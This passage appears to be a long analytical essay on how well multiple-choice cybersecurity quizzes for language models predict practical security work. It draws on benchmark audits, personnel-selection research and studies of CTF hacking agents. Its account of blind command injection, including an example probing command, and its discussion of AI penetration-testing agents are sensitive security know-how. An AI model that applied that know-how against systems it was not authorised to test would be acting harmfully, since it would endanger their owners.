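The top four models in the table answered 481, 480, 478 and 476 questions correctly. Sonnet 4.6 leads Gemma-4 by five questions. Since both answered the same 500, the comparison depends on the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. The evidence for Sonnet would be strongest if there were only five such questions, all in its favour. But if two equally good models disagreed on five questions, all five would favour the same model 2 × (1/2)⁵ of the time, or about 6%, which misses the conventional 5% threshold. Any other pattern of disagreement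 would be weaker evidence, so a buyer should treat the four models as tied on this quiz.

Berriche and colleagues estimated sampling error by repeatedly resampling the questions and recalculating the scores. Their margins range from about 0.4 points on RedSage-Bench's 30,000 questions to 7.5 points on MMLU's 100 computer security questions. They did not measure the additional variation between repeated runs.

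A larger quiz reduces sampling error but does not correct faults in the software. The same formula gives Gemma-4's original score of 4.0% a margin of less than two points, yet that score was 91 points below the standardised score.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when most models score too close to the maximum for their scores to distinguish them. CyberMetric's 80-question set is saturated. Of the 45 models that Keppler and colleagues tested for *CyberCertBench*, 26 scored 95% or more. GPT-5 and Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, both got 97.5%, two questions more than GPT-3.5 turbo, which got 95.0%.

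The same models' scores varied widely on questions from Cisco's networking certificates, with GPT-3.5 turbo at 67.0%, Qwen2.5 7B at 68.1% and GPT-5 at 85.5%. The models differ in what they know about networks and security, but CyberMetric's short set is too easy to show this difference.

Keppler and colleagues also sorted each benchmark's questions into easy, medium and hard groups by how many models got them right. They had GPT-5 describe the groups and then use its descriptions to classify new questions. On CyberMetric, GPT-5 did worse than random guessing, which the researchers attributed to a shortage of hard questions.

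The 500-question set still separates strong models from weak ones. The first and last models in the table above are 11 points apart, well beyond sampling error. But the top model, Sonnet 4.6, missed only 19 questions, so a perfect model would score less than four points higher. Berriche and colleagues ran these tests in April and May 2026, and newer models have probably closed some of that gap.

One remedy is to remove the easy questions. Keppler and colleagues made harder versions of their certificate tests by dropping every question that at least two of three small models answered correctly, about half of the total. Strong models lost little accuracy, while Qwen2.5 7B lost 25 points. Ministral 3B fell from 62% to 18%, but much of that drop follows from the method, because its answers helped determine which questions were dropped. Harder questions are also not necessarily closer to practice,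 since a question about an obscure document number could easily remain in the test.

### Memorised questions

Models learn from large collections of text, which may include the quiz itself. A standards quiz is supposed to measure knowledge of what an RFC requires, which a model can learn by training on the RFC. But a model that has seen a question beside its official answer can reproduce that answer without knowing anything else about the protocol, a problem researchers call contamination. CyberMetric may be contaminated because its questions have been public since 2024, but none of the 15 failures in the audit concerns memorised questions.

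The evidence on other security questions is indirect. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Knowledge with Cisco Certificates* (Keppler, Kunz and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on MMLU's widely available security questions with their scores on Cisco exam questions, which the researchers thought were less likely to be in training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did about equally well on both. Mistral Large 2, Qwen2 and especially Phi-3 did noticeably better on MMLU. The researchers saw this as a possible sign that test questions had leaked into the training data, but were careful not to accuse any company.

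Later results make that reading less convincing. In the 2026 tests for *CyberCertBench*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.0% on the MMLU questions and 54.5% on the Cisco ones, a gap of 26.5 points. For Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from the same family, the gap was 3.4 points. The two were presumably trained on similar data, and larger models generally memorise more, so leaked questions should have helped the larger one at least as much. A simpler explanation is that the Cisco questions are harder, especially for smaller models. The Cisco questions also came from public websites, so they may have been in the training data too.

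A better test would compare a model's scores on the published questions with its scores on new questions about the same passages of the standards. If it scored much higher on the published questions, memorisation would be the likely reason, since the subject and difficulty would be nearly the same.

### Answering without the question

Models can often choose the right option without seeing the question. CyberMetric includes a question about how often people should change their passwords. Suppose its options are "every 30 days", "every 60 days", "every 90 days" and "only after evidence of compromise". A model that sees only these options could pick the last because it is the odd one out. It could also infer the question and recall NIST's advice, which would at least show that it knows the advice.

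*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) contains the most relevant measurement. It includes a version of MMLU for which a language model wrote all the questions and options from documents, much as GPT-3.5 did for CyberMetric. A model trained to answer from the options alone, without seeing the questions, scored 61%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This result shows how many clues the options contain, but an ordinary model may not use them all. If one did, the correction for guessing would need a baseline of 61% instead of 25%, and a score of 90% would correspond to knowing only about 74% of the answers.

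Longer reasoning does not seem to make the problem much worse. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering beat chance when shown only the answer options, but longer reasoning did not significantly raise that accuracy. It is still unclear how models beat chance without seeing the question. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) mentions two explanations from earlier work: models may remember the question from training, or they may infer it from the options.

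How much to discount a score depends on why models can answer from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has three models answer without seeing the question and takes a majority vote. Models scored much higher on questions they could answer this way, but slightly lower on questions the toolkit flagged for shortcuts than on the rest. So some success from the options alone probably reflects real knowledge, and discarding every such question would remove good ones too.

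These four studies concern general tests. The only evidence for CyberMetric is weak: GPT-5's description of the easy questions in the 80-question set mentions implausible wrong options, but that description failed to predict which questions were easy. Rerunning the quiz with the question text removed would be a direct check.

### Grading the benchmarks

*MEQA* (Raldua Veuthey, Majid et al., 2025) proposes a scheme for grading question-and-answer benchmarks. It has eight criteria: memorisation robustness, prompt robustness, evaluation design, evaluator design, reproducibility, comparability, validity and reliability. These are divided into 44 narrower points, each marked from 1 to 5. Three people and GPT-4o graded a set of cybersecurity benchmarks. The three people agreed exactly on over 80% of the points and never differed by more than one mark.

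Average scores ranged from 2.7 to 3.6, with HarmBench-Cyber the highest. CyberMetric averaged 2.8 and SecEval 3.2. Most of the benchmarks scored poorly on prompt robustness, which requires testing a question in several wordings, and on reliability, which requires repeated runs and margins of error. Trying several prompts might well have exposed CyberMetric's stray X.

Raldua Veuthey and colleagues rated most of the benchmarks highly on reproducibility in MEQA, giving credit for public code, data and instructions. But when Berriche and colleagues compared the documentation with the released material in a later audit, they could not reproduce 61% of the settings from the documentation alone. SecEval, which stood out in MEQA for its evaluation design, gave GPT-5.4 a score for its error messages. Finding a fault like this requires running the code, not only confirming with a checklist that it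 exists.

To prevent memorisation, MEQA gives high marks for questions based on material published after a model's training ended. This works badly for standards quizzes, because a model answering from memory can't know what a new NIST revision says and would mostly be guessing. New questions about older documents would work better.

One of MEQA's validity criteria gives high marks only to benchmarks whose scores correlate strongly with success in practical tasks. The audit compared the benchmarks' tasks with one another and found that most rank models along a single scale of general strength, but it did not compare the benchmarks' scores with real security work. Berriche and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark can be reproducible and consistent and still fail to measure the real-world ability it is meant to represent. Even if every software fault were repaired and CyberMetric gave Sonnet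 4.6 the same 96.2% on every run, over 95% of its questions would still test mainly recall.

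## What exam scores show about people, and why models may differ

Employers have long used written tests of job knowledge to choose staff, and people who score higher do tend to work better. If the same holds for language models, a model that scores higher on a quiz about security standards should do better security work.

Keppler and colleagues tested models on Cisco's certification questions in 2024. They preferred these to GPT-written questions partly because the industry recognises and respects the exams. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o reached 80%, the assumed pass mark, on both an entry-level networking exam and an advanced security exam. A person with those marks would be a plausible candidate for a networking job. Whether the same is true of a model depends on why an employer can use exam marks to judge a person.

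### How well knowledge tests predict human work

Industrial psychologists usually measure a test's predictive validity by correlating people's scores with their supervisors' ratings of their work. For years, the standard figures were .48 for job-knowledge tests and .54 for work samples, in which candidates do part of the job. Both figures came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter.

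Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered both figures. For knowledge tests, they used 59 studies of tests written for the job in question, with an average correlation of .31. Supervisors' ratings are noisy, which makes any correlation with them look weaker than it is. To correct for this, the researchers divided by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which they took to be .60:

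.31 / √.60 = .40.

For work samples, 54 studies gave an average of .26, or .33 after a similar correction.

If scores and performance both follow bell curves, a validity of .40 means that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people is the better worker about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Validity varies between workplaces, and in about one in ten it is below .23.

The content of the test matters too. The 59 studies came from a larger set of 164, some of which used tests with little relevance to the job, such as a mechanical aptitude test for stenographers. The average correlation across all 164 was only .22 before correction.

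In *What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?*, Van Iddekinge, Krivacek and colleagues (2025) combined 87 samples and found that the tests had a validity of .30 for predicting job performance. Validity was .36 for tests of a specific job and .21 for tests of a whole occupation. It was .47 for tests used in hiring or promotion, but only .21 for certification tests. CyberMetric covers topics from cryptography to disaster recovery, so it resembles an occupation-wide exam more than a test for one job. With a validity of .21, the higher scorer of two people is the better worker about 57% of the time.

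They also found that job knowledge fully explained the relation between cognitive ability and job performance, which suggests that abler people did better work because they had learned more about the job. If the same were true of models, general capability would improve their security work mainly through knowledge, and a good quiz would measure most of what matters for that work. But the finding comes from correlations among people, and nobody has shown that it holds for models.

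A written test predicts performance slightly better than a sample of the work itself (.40 against .33), but the difference is small compared with the variation between studies. A supervisor's rating also reflects months of effort, reliability and cooperation, which a short practical exercise barely measures. A model's "job" is often a series of tasks much like those in a practical test, so these figures are no reason to prefer a quiz to a practical test for models.

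### The dispute over restricted range

Psychologists disagree about how far to adjust these correlations. If a company hires only the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores among the people it hires will be about 60% of the spread among all applicants. This narrowing, called range restriction, makes the correlation between scores and performance among those hired understate how well the test would predict performance among all applicants. A restriction of this size would justify a large upward correction.

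But Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, point out that about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom employers had hired on some other basis. Selection by interview, for example, narrows the range of knowledge scores only to the extent that interview results correlate with knowledge. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the spread of scores among those hired would usually be at least 90% of the spread among applicants. Earlier researchers had taken large corrections for this narrowing from studies of applicants and applied them to studies of existing employees as well.

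Critics answered that the range narrows in any workforce, because employers dismiss weak staff and promote strong staff out of the job. Sackett, Berry and colleagues replied in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* that researchers should correct for range restriction when they have the necessary data and otherwise leave the estimate alone.

The argument is mostly about tests of cognitive ability, for which the estimate fell from .51 to .31. Several of the critics returned to the subject in Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), *In defence of cognitive ability testing*. The argument matters much less for the two kinds of test relevant here.

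| Estimate | Job-knowledge tests | Work samples |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | .48 | .54 |
| Sackett and colleagues, no range correction | .40 | .33 |
| Sackett and colleagues, with range correction | .44 to .47 | .36 |
| Van Iddekinge and colleagues, job-specific tests | .36 | not covered |

Much of the drop from the 1998 figures came from better data. Schmidt and Hunter took their knowledge-test figure from a 1972 report on jobs in the petroleum industry and their work-sample figure from a 1974 narrative review.

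Sackett and colleagues see such averages as a guide to which tests are likely to be useful. Even for people, they advise against expecting the average validity in any particular workplace. Applying the averages to language models is a much larger extrapolation than applying them to another employer.

### Evidence on security certificates

Professional certifications are also job-knowledge tests, according to *Job Knowledge Tests*, a guide from the US Office of Personnel Management. The best-known security certification is the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP). There is very little direct evidence that its exam predicts performance, and no published study appears to compare CISSP exam scores with an independent measure of how well people do security work.

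ISC2, which issues the CISSP, surveyed 1,533 professionals in six countries for *Value of Certifications* (2026). All held at least one vendor-neutral certificate, and many reported that certification had improved their technical knowledge and job performance. They had spent time and often money on their certificates, and the findings include no independent measure of their work.

*Certifications in Cybersecurity Workforce Development*, a case study, tries to match the CISSP's requirements and subject areas to the competencies the industry wants. Such a comparison can show that an exam covers suitable subjects, but not that people who score higher do better work.

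Comparing CISSP holders with other staff would not show whether exam knowledge predicts practical competence either. As the University of Arizona's *CISSP Certification Frequently Asked Questions* explains, candidates must pass the exam, document their experience and education, and find a certified professional to vouch for their work history. If CISSP holders did better work, their experience might be the reason, and a model that passes the exam has met only one of these requirements.

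### Thirty people take the quiz

Tihanyi and colleagues tested CyberMetric's 80-question set on 30 volunteers recruited through social networks, universities, research institutions and large consulting firms. The volunteers answered from memory, which takes an expert 40 to 60 minutes. Nineteen had worked in cybersecurity for at least a year, nine had no experience, and the researchers excluded the other two.

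They report averages of about 72% for the experienced participants and 47% for the beginners. The first figure seems to be a mistake, because the 19 individual scores they publish average 75.3%. When grouped by experience, those scores rise steadily.

| Experience | People | Average score (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 46.5 | 21.25–63.75 |
| 1–5 years | 10 | 69.8 | 53.75–87.50 |
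| 5–10 years | 4 | 76.3 | 71.25–82.50 |
| More than 10 years | 5 | 85.8 | 82.50–88.75 |

So the quiz measures something that people acquire in the profession, but this is weak evidence that it predicts how well they work, since almost anything learned on the job would separate the two groups. A test of hospital slang, for example, would separate surgeons from accountants but would be a poor way to choose a surgeon. Years of experience also predict performance poorly; Sackett and colleagues found a correlation of only .07. That figure comes from people already in work, and the difference between a practitioner and a complete beginner is surely greater. But an employer choosing between two practitioners would learn little from a test that only tracked their years in the job.

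The two excluded participants had no security experience but scored 87.50% and 83.75%. Their average of 85.6% was almost the same as that of people with more than ten years in the field. Tihanyi and colleagues grew suspicious and found that 92% of the pair's wrong answers matched GPT-3.5's, and both participants admitted using it. The researchers had good reason to discard the scores, because GPT-3.5's answers didn't measure what the two participants knew. But the episode also shows that a score as high as a veteran's doesn't require years of security work, which no model has done.

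The study therefore provides no evidence of validity for models, since it measures nobody's practical work, human or machine.

### Where the analogy breaks down

People usually gain factual knowledge alongside practice. An engineer who knows which encryption settings a protocol forbids has probably configured a server that used the protocol, found that an old client could no longer connect, and had to decide what to do. Although an exam question covers only the settings, a correct answer suggests that the engineer has that experience too. A model can learn the same fact from the RFC, or from thousands of pages that repeat it, without ever having configured anything.

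Few people can remember much of a long standard unless they keep using it, so what they recall in a closed-book exam roughly reflects their work. On the five hardest questions, at most a quarter of participants gave the official answer, about what blind guessing would achieve. Three of these were the questions about the DLIES scheme, the source of elliptic curve recommendations and NIST's password advice. Experienced people evidently manage without knowing such details by heart. Models' memories differ greatly from ours and from one another's, so a higher score may simply reflect a larger model or more training text.

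A person can memorise a book of practice questions and pass an exam with little understanding, but this takes weeks of effort and most of the material is soon forgotten. Few enough people do this that an exam can still be useful to an employer. Language models, however, learn text as the ordinary first stage of their training.

The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) warned that training grades from written tests may depend more on verbal ability than job performance does. This is a greater concern with language models, which are first trained to predict text.

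Human candidates also share many abilities that a knowledge test doesn't need to measure. Nearly all of them can keep a goal in mind for a week, notice that a command has failed, and ask a colleague which server a request refers to. They differ more in what they know than in these abilities, so a knowledge test captures much of the difference between good and poor candidates. Models may differ greatly in all of these abilities, which four-option questions don't test.

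### The reply from training data

Models learn from much more than standards. Their training text includes source code, configuration files, incident reports, and forum threads where people explain how to fix someone's broken setup. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. This training adjusts a model's behaviour based on the results of its attempts, which is a lot like practice.

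This reply is right about what models can learn, so it would be wrong to claim that models in general know only the words of a standard. But it doesn't show that a quiz score predicts practical competence. Suppose two models were trained on the same NIST documents and RFCs, but only one was also trained extensively on real configurations. They could get the same score on a standards quiz and perform very differently on practical security work.

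Scores could still predict performance among ordinary commercial models, because a developer that can afford to train a model on a lot of text can usually afford a lot of practical training too. The prediction would be least reliable for a small model that someone had trained further on security documents to raise its score, which is the closest equivalent to a candidate cramming for an exam.

### A parallel from medicine

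Language models also do well on medical licensing exams. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on what happens when people rely on language models for medical advice. The experiment used 1,298 members of the British public and ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some worked with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use any source they liked, such as a search engine.

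When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in no more than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively, and did no better than the control group on either measure. Users often left out important symptoms, and sometimes the model mentioned the right condition but the user did not adopt it. Neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor trials with simulated patients predicted these failures.

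The fall from 94.9% to 34.5% may be a poor guide to security work, because the study used models from 2024 and lay participants who did not know which details mattered. A system administrator usually knows which log to give the model and can test a suggested fix before relying on it. An agent, meaning a model that runs commands itself, can read the configuration without anyone describing it.

The models' own results may be more relevant to agents, because no user was involved. Given the whole scenario, the models identified the problem far more often than they chose the right response. But identifying the problem was an easier task, because a model could list several conditions and needed only one to be relevant, while it had to choose a single course of action.

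## From recognising a fact to using it

A model that picks the right option in a multiple-choice quiz has recognised a fact. To use that fact in security work, the model must also recall it without being shown options, identify when it applies, and act on it with the tools available.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking competitions provide a good example. Players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. In some challenges, a website inserts visitors' text into a command on its server without checking it, so a player can add extra commands. Security engineers call this flaw command injection. It is "blind" if the site shows only whether a command succeeded and not what it printed. The useful fact is that a player can still learn what is on the server by sending commands that succeed only when the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes.

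Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, turned this fact into a multiple-choice question about which command would reveal whether the current folder has files starting with "f". The official answer is `ls | grep ^f | wc -l | grep 1`, which lists the files, keeps those that start with "f", counts them, and succeeds if the count contains a 1. A model can reach this answer by elimination. For example, one wrong option searches the whole disk with a command that normally succeeds even when it finds nothing.

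Without the options, the model has to write a working command from memory. It could even improve on the official command, which fails if there are two such files. The shorter `ls | grep ^f` works for any number of them.

Both versions of the question state that the vulnerability is blind command injection. A real challenge might present only a page that checks whether a server is online and displays "up" or "down". The model has to infer that the page might run a command and decide to test it. Then it has to send a test, discover that the site rejects spaces, find a way round that, and repeat the test letter by letter until it has the file's name.

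### The same facts with and without options

Ji and colleagues collected more than 10,000 write-ups, in which players explain how they solved a challenge, and kept 1,084 detailed ones. GPT-4 extracted up to two facts from each and wrote a multiple-choice question about each fact. DeepSeek, a model from another company, filtered out facts that did not match the write-up and faulty questions, which left 1,996 questions. The researchers then made an open version of each question by deleting the options and changing "which of the below" to "what". Two of the researchers checked a sample of 323 facts and questions and found slight inaccuracies in only two.

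The resulting benchmark, CTFKnow, is the closest available to a controlled comparison of recognition and recall in security, because each pair of questions tests the same fact in the same situation. GPT-4-Turbo graded the models' open answers, accepting one only if it would have the same effect as the official answer without any changes. Five undergraduate CTF players each tried 90 multiple-choice and 30 open questions, and the researchers graded their open answers by hand. These are the accuracies in per cent.

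| | Multiple-choice | Open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.83 | 50.70 |
| Llama-3-70B | 86.52 | 36.82 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.87 | 51.90 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.21 | 35.37 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 79.16 | 30.36 |
| Five students | 63.33 | 32.66 |

Lucky guesses explain little of the gap. After the standard correction for guessing, GPT-4o's 87.83% corresponds to knowing about 84% of the answers, so guessing accounts for about four of the 37 points it lost. Wrong options that were easy to rule out may account for more. Strict grading probably contributed too, since a nearly correct command received no credit. When the open model Qwen regraded GPT-4-Turbo's answers, their score rose from 51.90% to 55.26%.

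Llama-3-70B did slightly better than GPT-4-Turbo on the multiple-choice questions and 15 points worse on the open ones. A buyer who saw only the multiple-choice scores would have considered the two models about equal. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.7, but five models are too few for a precise estimate.

The students also lost about half their score without the answer options, so a large drop is not unique to models. But the models' lead over the students shrank. Llama-3-70B was 23 points ahead of the students on the multiple-choice questions and only four ahead on the open ones, while Mixtral went from 16 points ahead to two behind. Interpreting these models' multiple-choice scores in the same way as a student's would therefore have overrated both models.

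CTFKnow contains no questions about standards as rules, because Ji and colleagues exclude "security regulations" from their definition of technical knowledge. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a model recalls which agencies must follow a NIST publication or what counts as evidence of compliance. The closest evidence comes from hacking, partly because researchers have studied it more. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) found that work on agents concentrates on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with much less systematic attention to policy governance and long-running compliance checks.

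### Newer models

The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would almost certainly score higher on both versions. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) cites an evaluation, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, in which the most capable models solved nearly all medium-to-hard CTF challenges. No one seems to have repeated CTFKnow's paired test on such models, so it is unclear whether the gap between recognition and recall has narrowed.

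The closest repetition of the CTFKnow comparison uses small models. Suryanto and colleagues wrote 240 open questions from the same sources as their multiple-choice set, RedSage-Bench. Excluding their own models and Qwen3-8B, the model they built them on, the small models they tested scored between 71% and 80% on the multiple-choice questions. On the open questions, the models below the top three answered between 40% and 51% correctly. The two sets do not test the same facts, so this comparison is looser than CTFKnow's, but the drop is about as large.

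### Noticing a flaw without a hint

Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, came closer to testing whether models notice a problem. They showed five models 100 vulnerable pieces of Python code. In one condition, they told the model that the code had a vulnerability and asked what it was. In the other, they asked whether it had one. People graded the answers from 1 to 5.

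GPT-5-mini averaged 4.90 when told there was a flaw and 4.08 when not told. Without this hint, no other model's average fell by more than 0.25, and some rose slightly. GPT-5-mini scored well above the others with the hint, but slightly below Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. Two graders working independently agreed only moderately, so the grades are fairly rough.

Even in the condition without the hint, the flaw is easy to notice. The question is still about security, and a model that treats all code as flawed is never penalised, because every piece of code in the test has a flaw. In ordinary work, someone might ask the model to add a feature to the code without mentioning security.

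More information about the flaw did not always lead to a better repair. GPT-5-mini's repairs averaged 4.37 when it was told only that the code was vulnerable, and 4.09 when it was told the exact vulnerability. The difference may be noise, because the model gave only one answer per piece of code, but nothing here suggests that the missing name limited the repairs.

Siddiq and colleagues also compared quiz questions with a longer task, writing a report on the threats to each of 26 web applications. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B scored about the same on 124 quiz questions from websites (73% and 74%), but their reports averaged 81.0 and 48.6 out of 100. The comparison depends heavily on the quiz, because GPT-4o-mini also led on 142 questions from online courses, by 89% to 77%. The researchers conclude that models get worse as tasks demand more reasoning. However, report marks and quiz percentages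 are on different scales, and GPT-5-mini scored higher on its reports (92.8) than on the two quizzes (84% and 88%).

### Where attempts at whole challenges failed

To see why models that know the relevant technique still fail, Ji and colleagues read the logs of earlier systems that had attempted complete challenges. Many of the failures on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 challenges from the picoCTF competition, were unrelated to security knowledge. Sometimes the model wrote a script that needed a missing Python library and could not fix the errors that came up when it tried to install it. In other cases it had everything installed but could not debug its script.

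One challenge, Mini RSA, involves a message encrypted with RSA, which is secure only if nobody can split a certain large number into its prime factors. The model correctly worked out that it needed the factors. It then tried factoring algorithms until it ran out of time, instead of looking them up in online databases, which list the factors of many such numbers.

Ji and colleagues do not count how often each cause occurred. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers on systems that carry out simulated attacks. It attributes 19.7% of the failures of one such system, VulnBot, to tool errors. It also lists PentestEval, a benchmark that grades 346 separate stages of an attack. Models tested on PentestEval did worst at deciding what to do next.

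*PentestChain* (2026) describes a "knowledge-execution gap" that recurs in research on small and mid-sized models. Such a model may write a valid SQL injection (text that makes a database run an attacker's query) but fail to send it through the tool it has. Tools that specify exactly what inputs they accept recovered much of the lost performance without adding to the models' knowledge of security.

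### What happened when researchers supplied the knowledge

If a model fails because it lacks a fact, supplying the fact should help. Ji and colleagues tested this with CTFAgent, a system built on GPT-4-Turbo with two additions.

The first addition is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of texts and adds relevant passages to what the model reads. CTFAgent searches the facts used to build CTFKnow. When the model opens a program's code, CTFAgent finds the two facts whose example code is most similar to it and gives them to the model as hints. It searches again whenever the model proposes an attack.

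The second is a better working environment. The model can exchange messages with a remote server line by line, uses a better tool for turning machine code into readable code, and gets advice when it misuses a command. The researchers ran the system on InterCode-CTF with either addition removed, and compared it with the benchmark's original system. They counted the challenges the model solved and also those in which it at least identified the flaw.

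| System | Flaw identified | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 48 | 39 |
| Retrieval only | 69 | 61 |
| Better environment only | 76 | 59 |
| Both | 82 | 73 |

Part of the rise from 39 to 73 may come from extra rounds of commands rather than the two additions. The original system solved nothing after its fourth round, while CTFAgent could continue for 30. Comparisons among the three versions of CTFAgent avoid this problem. Adding retrieval to the version with the better environment solved 14 more challenges, and adding the environment to the version with retrieval solved 12 more. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference is too small to show which addition helped more.

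Missing facts were therefore one obstacle among several, and the model may have partly known many of the facts that seemed to be missing. GPT-4-Turbo had picked the right option for 86% of the facts in CTFKnow, so most of the hints contained something it could already recognise. Retrieval probably helped mainly by supplying facts the model partly knew when it needed them. But the useful hints may instead have come mostly from the 14% of facts it had got wrong, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

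Ji and colleagues' counts suggest that the environment did more to help the model find flaws, perhaps because it cannot spot a flaw in a program it is unable to read, while the retrieved facts did more to help it finish the attack. Ji and colleagues conclude instead that retrieval helps with both identifying and exploiting flaws, and that the environment helps mainly with exploiting them. But the number of flaws identified fell from 82 to 69 without the better environment, and only to 76 without retrieval. With the environment alone, the model solved 78% of the challenges in which it had identified the flaw, compared with 89% when it also had retrieval.

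The two additions also overlap, because the environment includes advice to look at the readable version of a program before starting the analysis, which is a form of expertise too.

On a harder set of 200 challenges from New York University, the original system solved 8, and so did CTFAgent with retrieval alone. CTFAgent solved 13 with only the better environment and 18 with both. The retrieved facts seem to have helped only when the model could act on them. CTFAgent gave up on 67 of these challenges. After a failed attempt, it sometimes identified another flaw worth trying, but then wrote about topics such as the significance of CTF competitions instead of testing it.

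A stronger model could do more with the same knowledge. When the researchers retried the 27 InterCode challenges that CTFAgent had failed with GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 11 of them. GPT-4-Turbo might also have solved a few on a second attempt.

*CRAKEN* (Shao, Xi and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of retrieval more cleanly by adding it to an existing agent and changing little else. The agent searched a collection of 1,298 write-ups, which excluded any from the competition that supplied the test challenges. On the same 200 challenges from New York University, retrieval raised the success rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 19.0% to 21.0%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 17.5% to 18.5% and GPT-4o from 10.5% to 11.5%. It lowered the rate of GPT-4.1 from 13.5% to 11.5% and DeepSeek V3 from 3.0% to 2.0%. The average gain across the five models was 0.2 percentage points, less than half a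 challenge. A search that also followed links between related concepts brought Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 22.0%.

Adding more knowledge sometimes lowered scores. When Shao and colleagues added collections of code and ready-made attacks to the write-ups, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell to 15.5%, below its score with no retrieval. They also split the work between two models. The system solved 19.0% of the challenges when the smaller Claude Haiku found the knowledge and Sonnet used it, but 13.5% when the roles were reversed. The ability of the model using the knowledge mattered more than that of the model finding it.

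### Training on security texts

Developers can also add knowledge by training a model on more security texts. Kassianik and colleagues, most of them at Cisco, produced Foundation-Sec-8B by training Llama 3.1 8B on a further 5.1 billion tokens of security material. Suryanto and colleagues produced RedSage by training Qwen3-8B on about 11.7 billion tokens, mostly from security-related web pages, and on a smaller collection of selected sources. They later trained it on 266,000 practice conversations about security. The table compares the models' accuracy, in per cent, before and after training on the texts alone. Each team ran its own tests.

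| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec | Qwen3-8B | RedSage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric, 500 questions | 84.8 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| SecBench, English | 73.5 | 72.3 | 82.8 | 81.8 |
| CTIBench, multiple-choice | 62.3 | 66.2 | 68.8 | 71.0 |
| CTIBench, root causes | 63.0 | 72.0 | 63.5 | 78.4 |

Training on billions of tokens of security text barely changed the CyberMetric scores. The largest gains came on CTIBench's root-cause task, in which the model reads a description of a vulnerability and names the type of weakness from a standard catalogue. This is closer to an analyst's work than a quiz is, because the model must interpret a new case and has no short list of options. CyberMetric scores therefore did not reflect most of the improvement from training. Across all nine of Suryanto and colleagues' security tests, the average gain was 3.75 points. A later version, also trained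 on the conversations, gained an average of 5.59 points, but only about 3.5 when the root-cause task is excluded.

Neither team measured success at a practical task with tools. Suryanto and colleagues left out CTF benchmarks because they are interactive. Kassianik and colleagues say that organisations are piloting or using Foundation-Sec for tasks such as validating configuration files and judging whether evidence meets a compliance requirement. The only result they report from such uses is an internal test in which a further-trained version beat Llama 3.1 8B by over 10% at identifying attack techniques in reports.

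RedSage's results show that a model can improve on multiple-choice questions with little or no improvement on open ones. The version trained on conversations beat Qwen3-8B by 3.9 points on the multiple-choice questions of RedSage-Bench, but was correct about equally often on the open questions. Suryanto and colleagues then trained it on general examples of good and bad answers, with no new security texts. Its multiple-choice score fell by 0.9 points, but its accuracy on the open questions rose to about seven points above Qwen3-8B's. The seven-point gap is uncertain because there were only 240 open questions, but the model with the best multiple-choice score did not have the best score on the open questions.

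Suppose a developer trained a model on every SP 800 publication and RFC, testing it before and after on a quiz and on real audits. If only the quiz score rose, better audits might have required something other than the new facts, the model might not have noticed when the facts applied, or it might only have become better at choosing between options. If only the audits improved, the training had probably strengthened something the quiz does not test, such as following a procedure to the end, although a quiz score already near its maximum could also have failed to reflect new knowledge. If both improved, that would be consistent with the model using its new knowledge in audits, but the training could have improved each separately.

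Other developers train models for the work more directly. He and colleagues list Pen-Strategist, whose developers used reinforcement learning to improve how it plans attacks. This method rewards a model for successful outputs. The system completed 47.5% more tasks on average. That kind of improvement might not show up at all in scores on a standards quiz.

### Does memory matter when the model can look things up?

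CyberMetric is a quiz that models answer from memory, but an agent at work can usually search the web or a folder of standards. There is a good case that the agent's memory hardly matters. Standards change often enough that a careful engineer would check the current text even after recalling the answer.

*Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Borah, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) provides an extreme example. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B 466 true-or-false statements about specific vulnerabilities, many of them too recent for it to know. Working from memory, the model answered "false" every time and scored 59.2%, the share of statements that were false. Its memory was useless here, but when the researchers supplied the right record with each statement, it scored 82.8%.

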